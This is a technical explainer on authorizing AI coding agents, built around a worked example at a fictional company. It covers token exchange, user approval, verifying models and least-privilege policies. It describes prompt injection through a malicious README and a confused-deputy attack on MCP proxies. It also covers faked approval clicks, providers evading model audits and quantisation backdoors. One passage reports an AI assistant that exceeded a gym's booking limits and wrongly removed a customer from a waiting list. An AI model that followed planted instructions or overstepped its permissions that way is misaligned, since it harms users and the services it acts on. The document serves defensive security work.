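The scheduler looks like one service to the agent, but several smaller programs handle each job. One checks the team's GPU allowance, another chooses a machine and a third starts the container. If they passed Moe's access token along, it could leak from any of them.

The scheduler can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which works only inside the service and only for one job. The transaction token contains Moe's name, a unique job number, the address the request came from, and the job's details: the repository, the script and four GPUs. An attacker who found the token in a log could not use it to submit a new job, because the scheduler does not accept transaction tokens from outside. If the attacker had access to the internal network and asked the third program to start the same job with forty GPUs, the program would have to compare that number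 with the signed one to detect the change. If it checked only the signature, it would start the larger job.

### Chains between organisations

After the evaluation, Moe wants the agent to post the result in Halden's issue tracker. An outside company hosts the tracker and runs its own authorization server, `auth.tracker.example`, which doesn't accept Halden's access tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method called identity and authorization chaining:

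1. The broker sends its current access token to Halden's authorization server and asks for a grant addressed to `auth.tracker.example`.
2. Halden's server returns a signed statement that the agent may act for Moe at the tracker.
3. The broker presents the statement to `auth.tracker.example`, which verifies Halden's signature, applies its own rules and issues an access token for the tracker.

The tracker company never has to accept a token that someone else issued for another purpose, and it can refuse the request or reduce the permissions. But it must trust Halden's authorization server beforehand and know which of its users `imoe` is. A standard can define how the statement names Moe and the agent, but the two companies still have to agree on which agents may act for whom.

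A variant called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant uses Moe's morning login. Halden's identity provider, the system that handles employee logins, gives the broker a signed record of that login. The broker exchanges the record for a grant, which it presents to the tracker's authorization server. Every authorization server involved must trust the same identity provider. Companies typically use this method to connect many online services because employees like Moe don't have to sign in again.

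MCP supports enterprise-managed consent through an optional extension. An administrator at Halden decides once that `coding-agent` may post to the tracker for any engineer, and the identity provider applies that rule to each request. Engineers see no approval page, so they cannot connect the agent to a service that Halden has not reviewed, and the administrator can end the connection for everyone at once. But one careless rule affects every engineer. The tracker's log may also show the agent acting for `imoe` even though she never agreed to that connection.

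Some companies instead reach outside services through an MCP proxy, which uses a single client identifier for all its users. The Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can turn such a proxy into a confused deputy. Suppose Moe has approved the proxy's access to the tracker, and the tracker's authorization server has stored her approval in a browser cookie. An attacker automatically registers a new client with the proxy, gives their own site as the return address, and sends Moe a link. When she clicks it, the tracker's server finds the cookie and skips its approval page. The proxy then sends the attacker a code that they can exchange for a token in Moe's name.

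Nothing is wrong from the tracker's side, because Moe did approve the proxy. Before contacting the tracker, the proxy must therefore ask her to approve each new client by name. The attack relies on automatic registration, which the July revision deprecates but proxies may still support.

### Where the link to the user is lost

Suppose `coding-agent` hands the write-up to another of Halden's agents, `report-writer`, which publishes it on the company wiki. The way `report-writer` gets its token determines what the wiki can record.

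| How `report-writer` gets access | Who appears in the wiki's log | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It follows a text message from `coding-agent` and uses its own permissions | `report-writer` | Moe and `coding-agent` |
| It exchanges a token for one that impersonates Moe | `imoe` | Both agents |
| It exchanges a token, and the authorization server names only the latest actor | `imoe` and `report-writer` | `coding-agent` |
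| It exchanges a token, and the authorization server keeps the earlier actors | `imoe`, `report-writer` and `coding-agent` | Nobody |

The text message is the easiest method to build, since both agents work in text, and it's the most dangerous. The wiki checks only `report-writer`'s permissions, so an engineer who isn't allowed to edit a page could have the agent edit it. Writing "this is for Ingrid Moe" in the message doesn't help, because an attacker could write the same words.

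To preserve the link, `coding-agent` first obtains a token whose audience is `report-writer`, just as it would for any other service. `report-writer` verifies it and exchanges it for a token for the wiki. But the exchange standard doesn't require the new token to name both parties, so Halden has to configure the authorization server to include both and test that it does.

Even a complete chain is only partly verified. When an authorization server issues a new token, it authenticates the current caller and usually copies the earlier actors from the old token. McGuinness warns that an earlier actor's name in the new token doesn't mean that actor was authenticated again. If the chain crosses three companies, the last one relies on the first two to have recorded it honestly. He recommends that services handling sensitive requests base their decision on the subject and the latest actor together,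 and treats the earlier names as context. Investigators can still use those names to see whose logs to request next.

Some agent tasks are not requested by a user. When `coding-agent` runs the same evaluation every night on a schedule, it should get a token in its own name. If it reused the authority Moe gave it on 7 October, the log would wrongly show that she had requested each run. Carleton's draft covers agents on a hosting platform. The platform signs a grant that identifies the agent, and the agent presents the grant to the service's authorization server.

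### Approval during a task

The evaluation shows that yesterday's change did make the model worse, and Moe asks the agent to undo it. The agent's token only permits reading. When the broker sends the request, the MCP server answers:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="repo:write",
  resource_metadata="https://git.halden.example/.well-known/
    oauth-protected-resource/planner/mcp"
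```

The broker can respond with step-up authorization, sending Moe back to the authorization server to approve a larger set of permissions. It asks for `repo:read repo:write`, because a token for `repo:write` alone might not let it read the files it has to change. If she approves, the broker retries the request with the new token. It should give up after a few failures, so a faulty server cannot keep sending her back for approval.

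The July revision clarifies that clients should keep earlier scopes when they request new ones, so users don't have to give repeated approvals during a long task. But a token can then accumulate every permission the agent has needed since the morning. Halden could keep the reading and writing tokens separate and discard the writing token once the agent has undone the change.

Many agents also ask for confirmation in their own windows. Suppose the coding agent displays "Undo yesterday's change to `planner`?" and Moe clicks "Allow". The click happens inside the agent's software, so the repository server can't verify it. A compromised agent could report a click that Moe never made, or show her one action and carry out another. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid agents to treat such a click as sufficient authorization. The agent has to send the request to the authorization server, which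 obtains and records Moe's decision before issuing a token.

Moe may be away from her browser when the agent needs an answer. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets the authorization server reach her on another device:

1. The broker sends the authorization server a request that identifies Moe and the permission it needs.
2. The authorization server sends a notification to the authenticator app on her phone.
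3. Moe reads the request and approves or refuses it there.
4. If she approves, the authorization server issues the token to the broker.

The agent never handles Moe's login, and an attacker who controls the agent's window cannot press the button on her phone but can still make the notification appear. If the contractor's README had misled the model into requesting write access, Moe would receive a genuine notification from Halden's authorization server, when she might be expecting one.

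Kasselman and colleagues admit that CIBA is poorly suited to approvals in the middle of a task, because only the client can start a request. In a long chain, the service that discovers the need for approval may be several calls away from the client. Suppose the program that starts Moe's job finds that the job would use the last free GPUs, which Halden's rules allow only with her consent. The program isn't the client, so it can't start a CIBA request. It can send an error back to the broker, which asks Moe and resubmits the job. That works if the job hasn't done anything yet. If it has already copied data or used up part of an allowance, starting again may repeat those steps, and CIBA has no way to pause the job and resume it after she answers. IDPro's account of the draft also identifies approval during execution as a gap that needs new work.

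More approvals don't necessarily give a user more control. Dissanayaka observes that OAuth records consent once, while an agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never expected. But if Moe were asked about every call, she would soon start approving them without reading, a danger the OpenID Foundation's paper also raises. Halden could ask only before the agent changes something, and have the authorization server write the notification from the structured request instead of using the model's description. The wording matters because a `repo:write` token allows more than the change Moe is asked to approve. The agent could use it to undo yesterday's change, and also to make any other change to `planner` until the token expires.

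## Checking which model is running

The certificates and tokens that `coding-agent` presents identify the agent's software and the engineer it acts for, but not the language model whose output led to a request. Moe's question also involves a second model, Halden's route planner, whose weights the evaluation job loads. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they largely determine its behaviour. If the job loaded last month's weights by mistake, Moe could not trust its result for yesterday's change.

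"Authenticating a model" can mean checking that its files are unaltered, that a particular machine has loaded them, or that they produced a particular reply. Halden has the route planner's files and can check them directly, but it receives only replies from the hosted language model.

### Unaltered files

Halden can identify model files by their digests, as it does the agent's container image. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single weight produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. But an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a digest stored beside it, so the publisher has to sign the digest.

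A model usually consists of several files, such as weights and settings. If the publisher signed each one separately, someone could combine genuine files from different versions. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, therefore recommends one signature over a list of all the files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for such signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation. Halden's training team would use it for version 3.2 of the route planner as follows:

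1. The signing program computes a digest for each file. It can split very large files into pieces and process them in parallel.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest:

```
weights-1.safetensors   sha256:91c4e7...
weights-2.safetensors   sha256:5be08a...
config.json             sha256:0ad2f6...
```

3. It signs the manifest with the team's private key, and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file. The model's own files don't change.
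4. Before the evaluation job loads the model, a verifying program checks the signature with the team's public key.
5. The program computes the digests again from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If they differ, the job stops.

The foundation's reference software does this with two commands, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents:

```
model_signing sign key planner-3.2 \
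  --private_key key.priv --signature planner-3.2.sig
model_signing verify key planner-3.2 \
  --public_key key.pub --signature planner-3.2.sig
```

CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before publication. For the same reason, the user should verify the files after downloading them and again just before loading them.

A team that doesn't want to guard a long-lived signing key can use Sigstore's keyless method. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs with it. Sigstore records the event in a public log that nobody can edit, so a team that watches the log can notice a stranger signing in its name. The verifier has to specify which signer it expects, or it would accept a valid signature from anyone with an account.

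A valid signature shows who published a model, but not that the model is safe or works well. If someone had poisoned the training data, the team would unknowingly sign the damaged model. A publisher can include a test score in the signed statement, but the signature proves only who claimed that score. An old version with a known fault also still has a valid signature, so Halden's job should require the digest of the `planner-3.2` manifest as well as the team's signature.

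### The files a machine has loaded

A program can verify one set of files and then load another. Halden controls the program on its own machines, but on a rented machine it needs evidence from the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The hardware signs a report of measurements, which are digests of the software that started in that area.

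These measurements cover the startup process, the operating system and the programs. Weights often arrive later as data, so the report may not identify them unless someone ties them to the measured software. Suppose Halden runs Moe's evaluation on a rented machine, using confidential customer routes as test data. Its key server should release the decryption key only to a job running `planner-3.2`:

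1. Halden builds a loading program that contains the digest of the `planner-3.2` manifest and refuses any other files.
2. The rented machine starts this loader in the protected area, and the hardware measures it.
3. The loader copies the model files into protected memory, verifies them there, and loads that copy. The machine's operator therefore can't swap the files after the check.
4. The loader generates a key pair. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the loader's public key and a random number that the key server has just sent.
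5. The key server verifies the report, compares the measurement with the one Halden approved, and encrypts the data key so that only this loader can read it.

A loader built for different weights would have a different measurement and get no key. Halden could instead use one loader for all versions and include the manifest's digest as a separate value in the report. The key server would then have to check both the measurement and the digest. In either design, someone has to inspect the loader's code, because a faulty loader that ignored a mismatch would also produce a genuine report.

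The data's owner can't always make this inspection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat it as optional, and note that without it the data's owner must trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. When the weights are secret, an outside customer can still use a digest to check that the model is the one an auditor tested.

The name `planner-3.2` may also cover several configurations that behave differently. The same problem affects language models, whose operators often change them without touching the original weights:

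| Change | Digest of the original weight files | What the hardware report also has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights applied to the model | Unchanged | The adapter's digest and whether the program uses it |
| Editing the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request | Unchanged | The digest of the prompt |
| Quantising the model before distribution, which stores each weight with fewer bits | No longer applies, because the files are new | The new files' digest, with a signed link to the original if the service needs one |
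| Quantising the model while loading it | Unchanged | The loader's settings |

A service that requires all of these values to match would reject the model after a harmless edit to the prompt, but one that checks only the original weights would accept an adapter that removes the model's safeguards.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record that links a quantised model to its original and lists the rounding error in each layer. Unusually large errors could reveal tampering. Sharif also cites research in which attackers built models that looked harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7%. The error figures might not reveal this, because an attacker could prepare the original so that ordinary rounding produces the malicious version. A company therefore has to test the quantised model itself.

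### Testing replies from a hosted model

A provider's reply usually includes a model name, but the name is only the provider's claim. Relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models, have the greatest incentive to cheat because they can charge for an expensive model and send some requests to a cheap one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, with random sampling on, so that each gives varied replies. The test measures how alike two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they match. It then computes:

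```
distance = average similarity within the trusted replies
         + average similarity within the suspect replies
         - 2 × average similarity between the two groups
```

If both groups come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the auditor can mix the two groups, split them at random many times and recompute the distance for each split. The auditor reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original.

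In simulations with 25 prompts and 250 replies from each side, the test detected a median of 77.4% of alterations such as quantisation and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They ran each test ten times with a stricter 1% threshold, and 11 endpoints failed. Each test cost less than $1.

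Failing the test showed only that an endpoint's replies followed a different pattern from those of Meta's published weights. The provider might have quantised the model or changed the method for selecting words. Some endpoints differed from the original as much as a different model would have, but that doesn't prove a substitution either. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

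### Fingerprints of particular models

Fingerprinting is an attempt to identify the model behind an endpoint. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose replies are most similar. They tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised.

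In a test on three honest endpoints and three that served substitute models, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of its decisions and missed substitutes in 5%. The corresponding rates for Gao and colleagues' test, with 600 requests per endpoint, were 4.67% and 18.67%. These figures come from only six endpoints, so they may not apply to other models.

Some of the field results are also hard to explain as fraud. LLMmap matched one service's GPT-5-mini to the more expensive GPT-5. It matched two services' GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but both scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model that small would probably have done much worse. LLMmap may have picked the nearest model in its database when the real one wasn't there. The evidence that many of these services differed from the official ones is therefore stronger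 than the evidence about what they ran instead.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases a fingerprint on obscure facts, such as when a minor railway station opened. Models tend to agree on well-known facts and answer very obscure questions inconsistently. On questions between these extremes, one model may keep giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others often give different ones. The auditor collects such questions from the official service, then asks them again to measure how often the official model's answers change.

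Suppose the genuine model contradicts itself on 8 of 100 questions. Its true rate could be higher, so the method uses a 99% upper confidence limit, about 16.6%. At that rate, a relay serving the genuine model would give 24 or more mismatches in a new round of 100 questions less than 5% of the time, so the auditor flags the relay if it gives at least 24.

In tests on 16 commercial models, Fang and colleagues' method detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 genuine models. Sixteen genuine models are too few to establish a very low error rate, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. Another 30 trials of genuine models with different settings also produced no false alarms, but they involved only five models. On six real platforms, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. Once the auditor has built the fingerprint,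 testing an endpoint advertised as GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

Other methods still raise false alarms when a provider changes a model's settings but not the model itself. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a test that flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's replies are. But it also flagged 61% of changes between minimum and high reasoning effort on the same model. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that configuration changes could make a test of 16 models reject a genuine one. An auditor should therefore ask about settings before accusing a provider of fraud.

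These tests help Halden less because it buys directly from the model's developer, and there is no service more official than the developer's to compare with. The platform team can save replies today and test next month whether the model has changed, but it can't test whether today's model is the advertised one.

### How a provider can defeat a test

*API-TAIL* (2026) identifies the hardest case as a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for only a small share of requests.

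Using a substitute model for only some requests saves the provider money and, according to *API-TAIL*, leaves most replies unchanged. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the substitute would give 40 mismatches if it answered every question, but the relay uses it for only 15% of requests. The auditor would expect about 13 mismatches, well below the limit of 24. Fang and colleagues have a separate method for detecting partial substitution, which repeats each batch of questions and compares the results with the official model's record for the same batch. In simulations, it detected substitution rates as low as 15% in 95% of trials.

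A provider might also recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists this among the ways to evade an audit, with mixing models at random and giving customers less information. Private questions that resemble ordinary use are harder to recognise, but Fang and colleagues offer no guarantee against a provider that identifies them perfectly. A pass covers only the period of the test, since the provider can change models the next day.

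### Recomputing or proving a reply

An auditor who has the model's weights can check individual replies. A language model produces text one fragment at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next fragment and chooses one using random numbers, which are determined by a starting value called the seed. If the provider and auditor use the same seed and settings, the auditor's copy should make almost the same choices.

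*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes feeding the prompt and the finished reply through the model in a single pass. This gives the probabilities at every position, so the auditor doesn't have to generate the reply again fragment by fragment. The auditor applies the seed to these probabilities and counts the fragments that differ from the reply. A few may differ even without any dishonesty, because computers can round the same calculation slightly differently.

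*DiFR* (2025) also uses a shared seed, and argues that this leaves a dishonest provider almost no freedom to choose different text. For open models, an auditor can already run a simpler check by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the random choice. *DiFR* includes a small trial of this check on companies serving Llama 3.1 8B.

The auditor can choose which replies to check after the provider has sent them, so the provider can't prepare for the check. Suppose the provider uses another model for 10% of 1,000 replies. If the auditor checks 50 at random, and each check reliably exposes a substitute, the chance of missing every substitute is about 0.5%. The auditor needs hardware that can run the model, but only for those 50 checks. Halden can't run this check on its hosted model, because the developer keeps the weights secret. The developer could use the method to check a cloud company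 that runs the model for it.

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a provider show which weights it used without sharing them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then computes a proof, which the customer can check, that a reply came from those weights. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that earlier methods still take minutes per query for large language models, and proposes a lighter method that commits to the model's intermediate results and checks a few of them. Even a perfect proof shows only that the committed weights were used, so someone still has to confirm that they belong to the advertised model.

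Signing each reply takes much less computation. In Sharif's proposal, the provider signs the digests of the prompt, the reply and the weights, along with the time and a random number. Without trusted hardware, a dishonest provider could put any digest in that statement, although Halden could use the signature in a later dispute. If only a measured program on trusted hardware held the signing key, Halden could rely on the statement as far as it trusted the hardware and the program. The proposal was an individual Internet-Draft, which expired on 2 October 2026.

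### When a service needs to know the model

Even if Halden's repository server required proof that an approved model had produced the output behind each request, that model could still follow the malicious instructions in the contractor's README. A compromised agent could also obtain a genuine signed reply and then make an unrelated request. Whenever the provider updated the model, the server would lock the agent out until someone approved the new version. Limiting the agent to reading one repository protects the server more, and it works whatever model the agent uses.

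Other parties have better reasons to check which model is running. A researcher who publishes a result about a named model needs to know that the model produced it. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used shadow APIs, so some of those papers may attribute results to the wrong model. A company that owns secret weights needs to know which program will load them. A customer paying for an expensive model wants to receive that model.

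A clinic that has tested one model for medical questions also has reason to check which model a service is running, but it would have to test the service's answers too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's service and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs, even though the fingerprints matched in all three cases. The shadow APIs may have run the genuine model with its reasoning reduced to save money.

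For most services, the agent's operator is the right party to hold responsible. Halden's platform team, already recorded as the agent's owner, also chose the model and can test it with the agent's instructions and tools. The repository server has access to none of these parts, and the model's developer has access to only some of them. CoSAI similarly holds companies that build models into their own systems responsible for making sure the whole system meets the required standards.

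Whoever runs the repository server can hold Halden responsible for what its agent does, even if Halden's provider deceived it about the model. The risk of deception gives Halden a reason to demand evidence from the provider. A more serious problem is that blaming someone afterwards doesn't undo the harm, so a service that controls dangerous equipment might accept only agents that an independent body has tested. The service would need to check the agent's code, instructions and adapters along with the weights, because the tests would apply to that combination.

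Moe's evaluation needs less. Halden can record the verified digest of `planner-3.2` with her results, because the results depend on those weights. In the agent's log, Halden can record the language model's name and version as the provider reported them, and mark them as unverified.

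## Setting the narrowest permissions a task allows

Whichever model `coding-agent` uses, the repository server and the scheduler can limit what it does. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with British, Canadian, New Zealand and American agencies, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency and a co-author, announced the guidance on 1 May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants agents to have the minimum access for the shortest time. The NCSC published further interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls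 for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will replace it.

Someone still has to turn a request like Moe's into specific permissions. Kasselman and colleagues treat this as a planning step before the agent asks for access, and their draft doesn't cover it.

### From a task to a policy

Halden's platform team could work in four steps:

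1. List the actions the task requires, as calls that a service will receive.
2. For each action, name the resource, the operation, a limit and a duration.
3. Remove every permission the task does not use.
4. Deny everything else, except for a few actions that a person may approve.

For Moe's question, the first two steps give this list:

| Action | Resource | Operation | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
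| Read the code | `planner` | Read files | This repository only | Until 10:00 |
| Call the model | Halden's workspace at the provider | Model calls | $1 | Until 10:00 |
| Run the evaluation | The `evaluation` queue | Submit `eval/run.py` from yesterday's commit, `7be2d15` | Four GPUs for 30 minutes, without internet access | Until 10:00 |
| Undo the change | Commit `7be2d15` | Revert | Only if Moe approves | Until 10:00 |

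Suppose the team's first draft also let the agent cancel jobs and let jobs reach the internet. Last month's logs show that no evaluation cancelled a job, so the team removes that permission. Three evaluations used the internet, all to download the same software package, so the team adds the package to the container image and removes internet access too. Logs are an imperfect guide, because the agent may have done things it didn't need to do, and a month may not include a rare but legitimate action.

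The team writes the result in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon. Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit`.

```
// Read the repository
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coding-agent",
  action == Action::"readFile",
  resource in Repo::"planner"
) when {
  context.user == "imoe" && context.time < 1791367200
};

// Run the evaluation
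permit (
  principal == Agent::"coding-agent",
  action == Action::"submitJob",
  resource == Queue::"evaluation"
) when {
  context.user == "imoe" && context.time < 1791367200 &&
  context.script == "eval/run.py" &&
  context.commit == "7be2d15" &&
  context.gpus <= 4 && context.minutes <= 30 &&
  context.internet == false
};

// Undo yesterday's change, once Moe has approved
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coding-agent",
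  action == Action::"revertCommit",
  resource == Commit::"7be2d15"
) when {
  context.user == "imoe" && context.time < 1791367200 &&
  context has approvedBy && context.approvedBy == "imoe"
};
```

The number 1791367200 is 10:00 UTC. The commit fixes the script's contents. Without it, anyone who could change `eval/run.py` could change what the rule permits. The policy leaves out the $1 limit because Cedar evaluates one request at a time and keeps no running total, so Halden's gateway to the model service has to enforce the limit. The scheduler has to cut the job off from the internet when it starts the container, because `internet == false` is otherwise only a statement in the request.

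Three requests show how the policy works:

| Time | Request from `coding-agent`, for `imoe` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | Run `eval/run.py` from `7be2d15` on four GPUs for 30 minutes, without internet access | Allowed by the second rule |
| 09:05 | Run `licence-check.sh`, with internet access | Denied, because no rule matches |
| 09:40 | Revert `7be2d15` | Sent to Moe for approval |

The 09:05 request comes from the contractor's malicious README, and the scheduler refuses it without having to recognise the attack.

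Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the third result takes two queries. The repository server's first query returns "deny" because nobody has approved the revert. The server then sends a second query that assumes Moe has approved it. This one returns "allow", so the authorization server sends a notification to her phone. If the second query also returned "deny", the authorization server would not notify her. Her approval has to reach the repository server in a signed token. The rule permits much less than a `repo:write` token, but it works only if the repository server offers reverting a commit as a separate operation.

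Each service must check the policy on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional customer-support agent that relies on permission decisions made at startup. An attacker who takes over a connected scheduling tool can then use sensitive account functions that should need a check each time.

### The user's permissions and the agent's

`coding-agent` serves forty engineers, so its own permissions have to cover every repository that any of them might ask about. When it acts for Moe, it should be able to do only what its own permissions, hers and the task all allow:

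```
allowed = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions
```

If the repository server checked only the agent's permissions, an engineer with no access to a repository could have the agent read it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example, in which a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider isn't in the IT group allowed to delete them. If the server checked only the permissions of the engineer using the agent, a misled agent could damage every repository that engineer works on.

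Kasselman and colleagues require services to use both the agent's identifier and the user's when deciding whether to allow a request. With Cedar, the repository server can check the request twice, first with the agent as the principal and then with Moe, and proceed only if both checks return "allow". The nightly evaluation has no user, so only the agent's and the task's permissions apply.

The intersection can still be too broad if the permissions that go into it are too broad. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. If the system let any logged-in customer do these things, checking the customer's permissions would not have stopped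 the agent.

### Scopes, rules and tokens that can be narrowed

Halden could express the same limits in several ways, which suit different parts of the system.

| Mechanism | How it could express the evaluation permission | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scope | `jobs:submit` | A fixed name, with no room for the script or the number of GPUs |
| Rich authorization request | A structured description of the job | Each service has to define and check its own fields |
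| Role | `coding-agent` has the role "evaluator" | Everyone with the role gets the same permissions, and finer limits require many roles |
| Attribute rule | Agents may submit jobs for repositories that the user's team owns | A wrong or outdated attribute gives a wrong answer |
| Policy engine, such as Cedar | The policy above | Services have to supply accurate details with every query |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | A token to which the agent can add further limits | Services have to understand every limit |

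Scopes are the most widely supported option, but they accumulate because a client keeps its old scopes when it requests more. They can also be too broad from the start. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client requests every scope the server lists if the server's first refusal doesn't specify any. Halden can limit accumulation by starting a new grant for each task and discarding the old refresh token. OAuth also lets a client request fewer scopes when it refreshes a token, so the broker can drop `repo:write` once the agent has finished writing.

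Rich authorization requests, which the IETF standardised as RFC 9396, add a field called `authorization_details` to an OAuth request. For Moe's evaluation, it could contain:

```
[{
  "type": "halden_job",
  "locations": ["https://scheduler.halden.example"],
  "actions": ["submit"],
  "script": "eval/run.py",
  "commit": "7be2d15",
  "max_gpus": 4
}]
```

The authorization server can show Moe these details when it asks for her approval, and can include them in the access token for the scheduler to enforce. MCP's authorization rules do not list RFC 9396 among the standards they are based on, so an MCP client may not support it.

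Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow a token without contacting the server that issued it. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Suppose the scheduler has a secret key `K` and issues a token with two conditions:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "read job logs")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repo = planner")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 10:00")
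```

The agent receives the three pieces of text and `s2`, but not `K`, `s0` or `s1`. Before passing the token to its sub-agent `log-reader`, it adds the condition "job = 8841" and computes `s3 = HMAC(s2, "job = 8841")`. It passes on the four pieces of text with `s3` in place of `s2`. The sub-agent can add more conditions but can't remove any, because that would require an earlier code, and nobody can compute `s2` from `s3`. The scheduler recomputes the chain from `K` and checks every condition.

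Any service that verifies a macaroon this way needs `K`, and could use it to forge tokens. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this by using public-key signatures. In both formats, the original holder keeps the broader token, and the issuer has no record of the narrower one. A thief can use a copied token unless one of its conditions requires proof of possession. *AgentCap* (2026) forwards an agent's tool call only after it has been authorized by a capability, the kind of unforgeable ticket that Hardy recommended.

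### Letting a model write the rules

The evaluation policy is worth writing by hand because Halden's engineers run evaluations every day. But Moe could ask the agent almost anything, and the platform team can't write a policy for each question. Without one, the agent would need broad permissions, which attackers can exploit. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 100 ordinary requests and five planted attacks for each. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose one step at a time, and 79.05% when it planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which the study attributes to these models' skill at following complex instructions.

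One response is to prompt the model to prefer tools with the fewest permissions, and to try others at the same level before using a more powerful one, as in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). But the model could ignore the prompt, so a service still needs a check outside the model.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, combine a model that writes policies with a fixed program that enforces them. Their main example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

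1. The policy-writing model reads the user's request before the agent has read any outside text. It writes a rule that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack.
3. A solver, a program that answers questions of logic, compares the old and new policies. If every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as it does here.
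4. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is `alice`. The model narrows the Slack rule to messages for `alice`, and this takes effect automatically.
5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this misleads the policy-writing model into proposing a rule for sending email, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and someone can refuse it.

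Shi and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while encountering text planted to redirect them. ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. In the main tests, GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies, and the system automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user.

| Who wrote the rules | Benchmark | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
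|---|---|---|---|
| The model, plus a hand-written rule allowing harmless read-only tools | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| The model, with the first policy never updated | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| The model, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 0% |
| The model alone | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| People | ASB | 70.3% | 0% |

Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before in the main tests on both benchmarks. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of genuine ones. Progent does not address attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as tricking an agent into favouring one product among several valid choices. It also does not cover attacks that change only what the agent tells the user.

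*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool's reply could cause an update to loosen the policies. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions. If they are approved automatically, as in the main tests, a misled policy-writing model can still grant the attacker's request.

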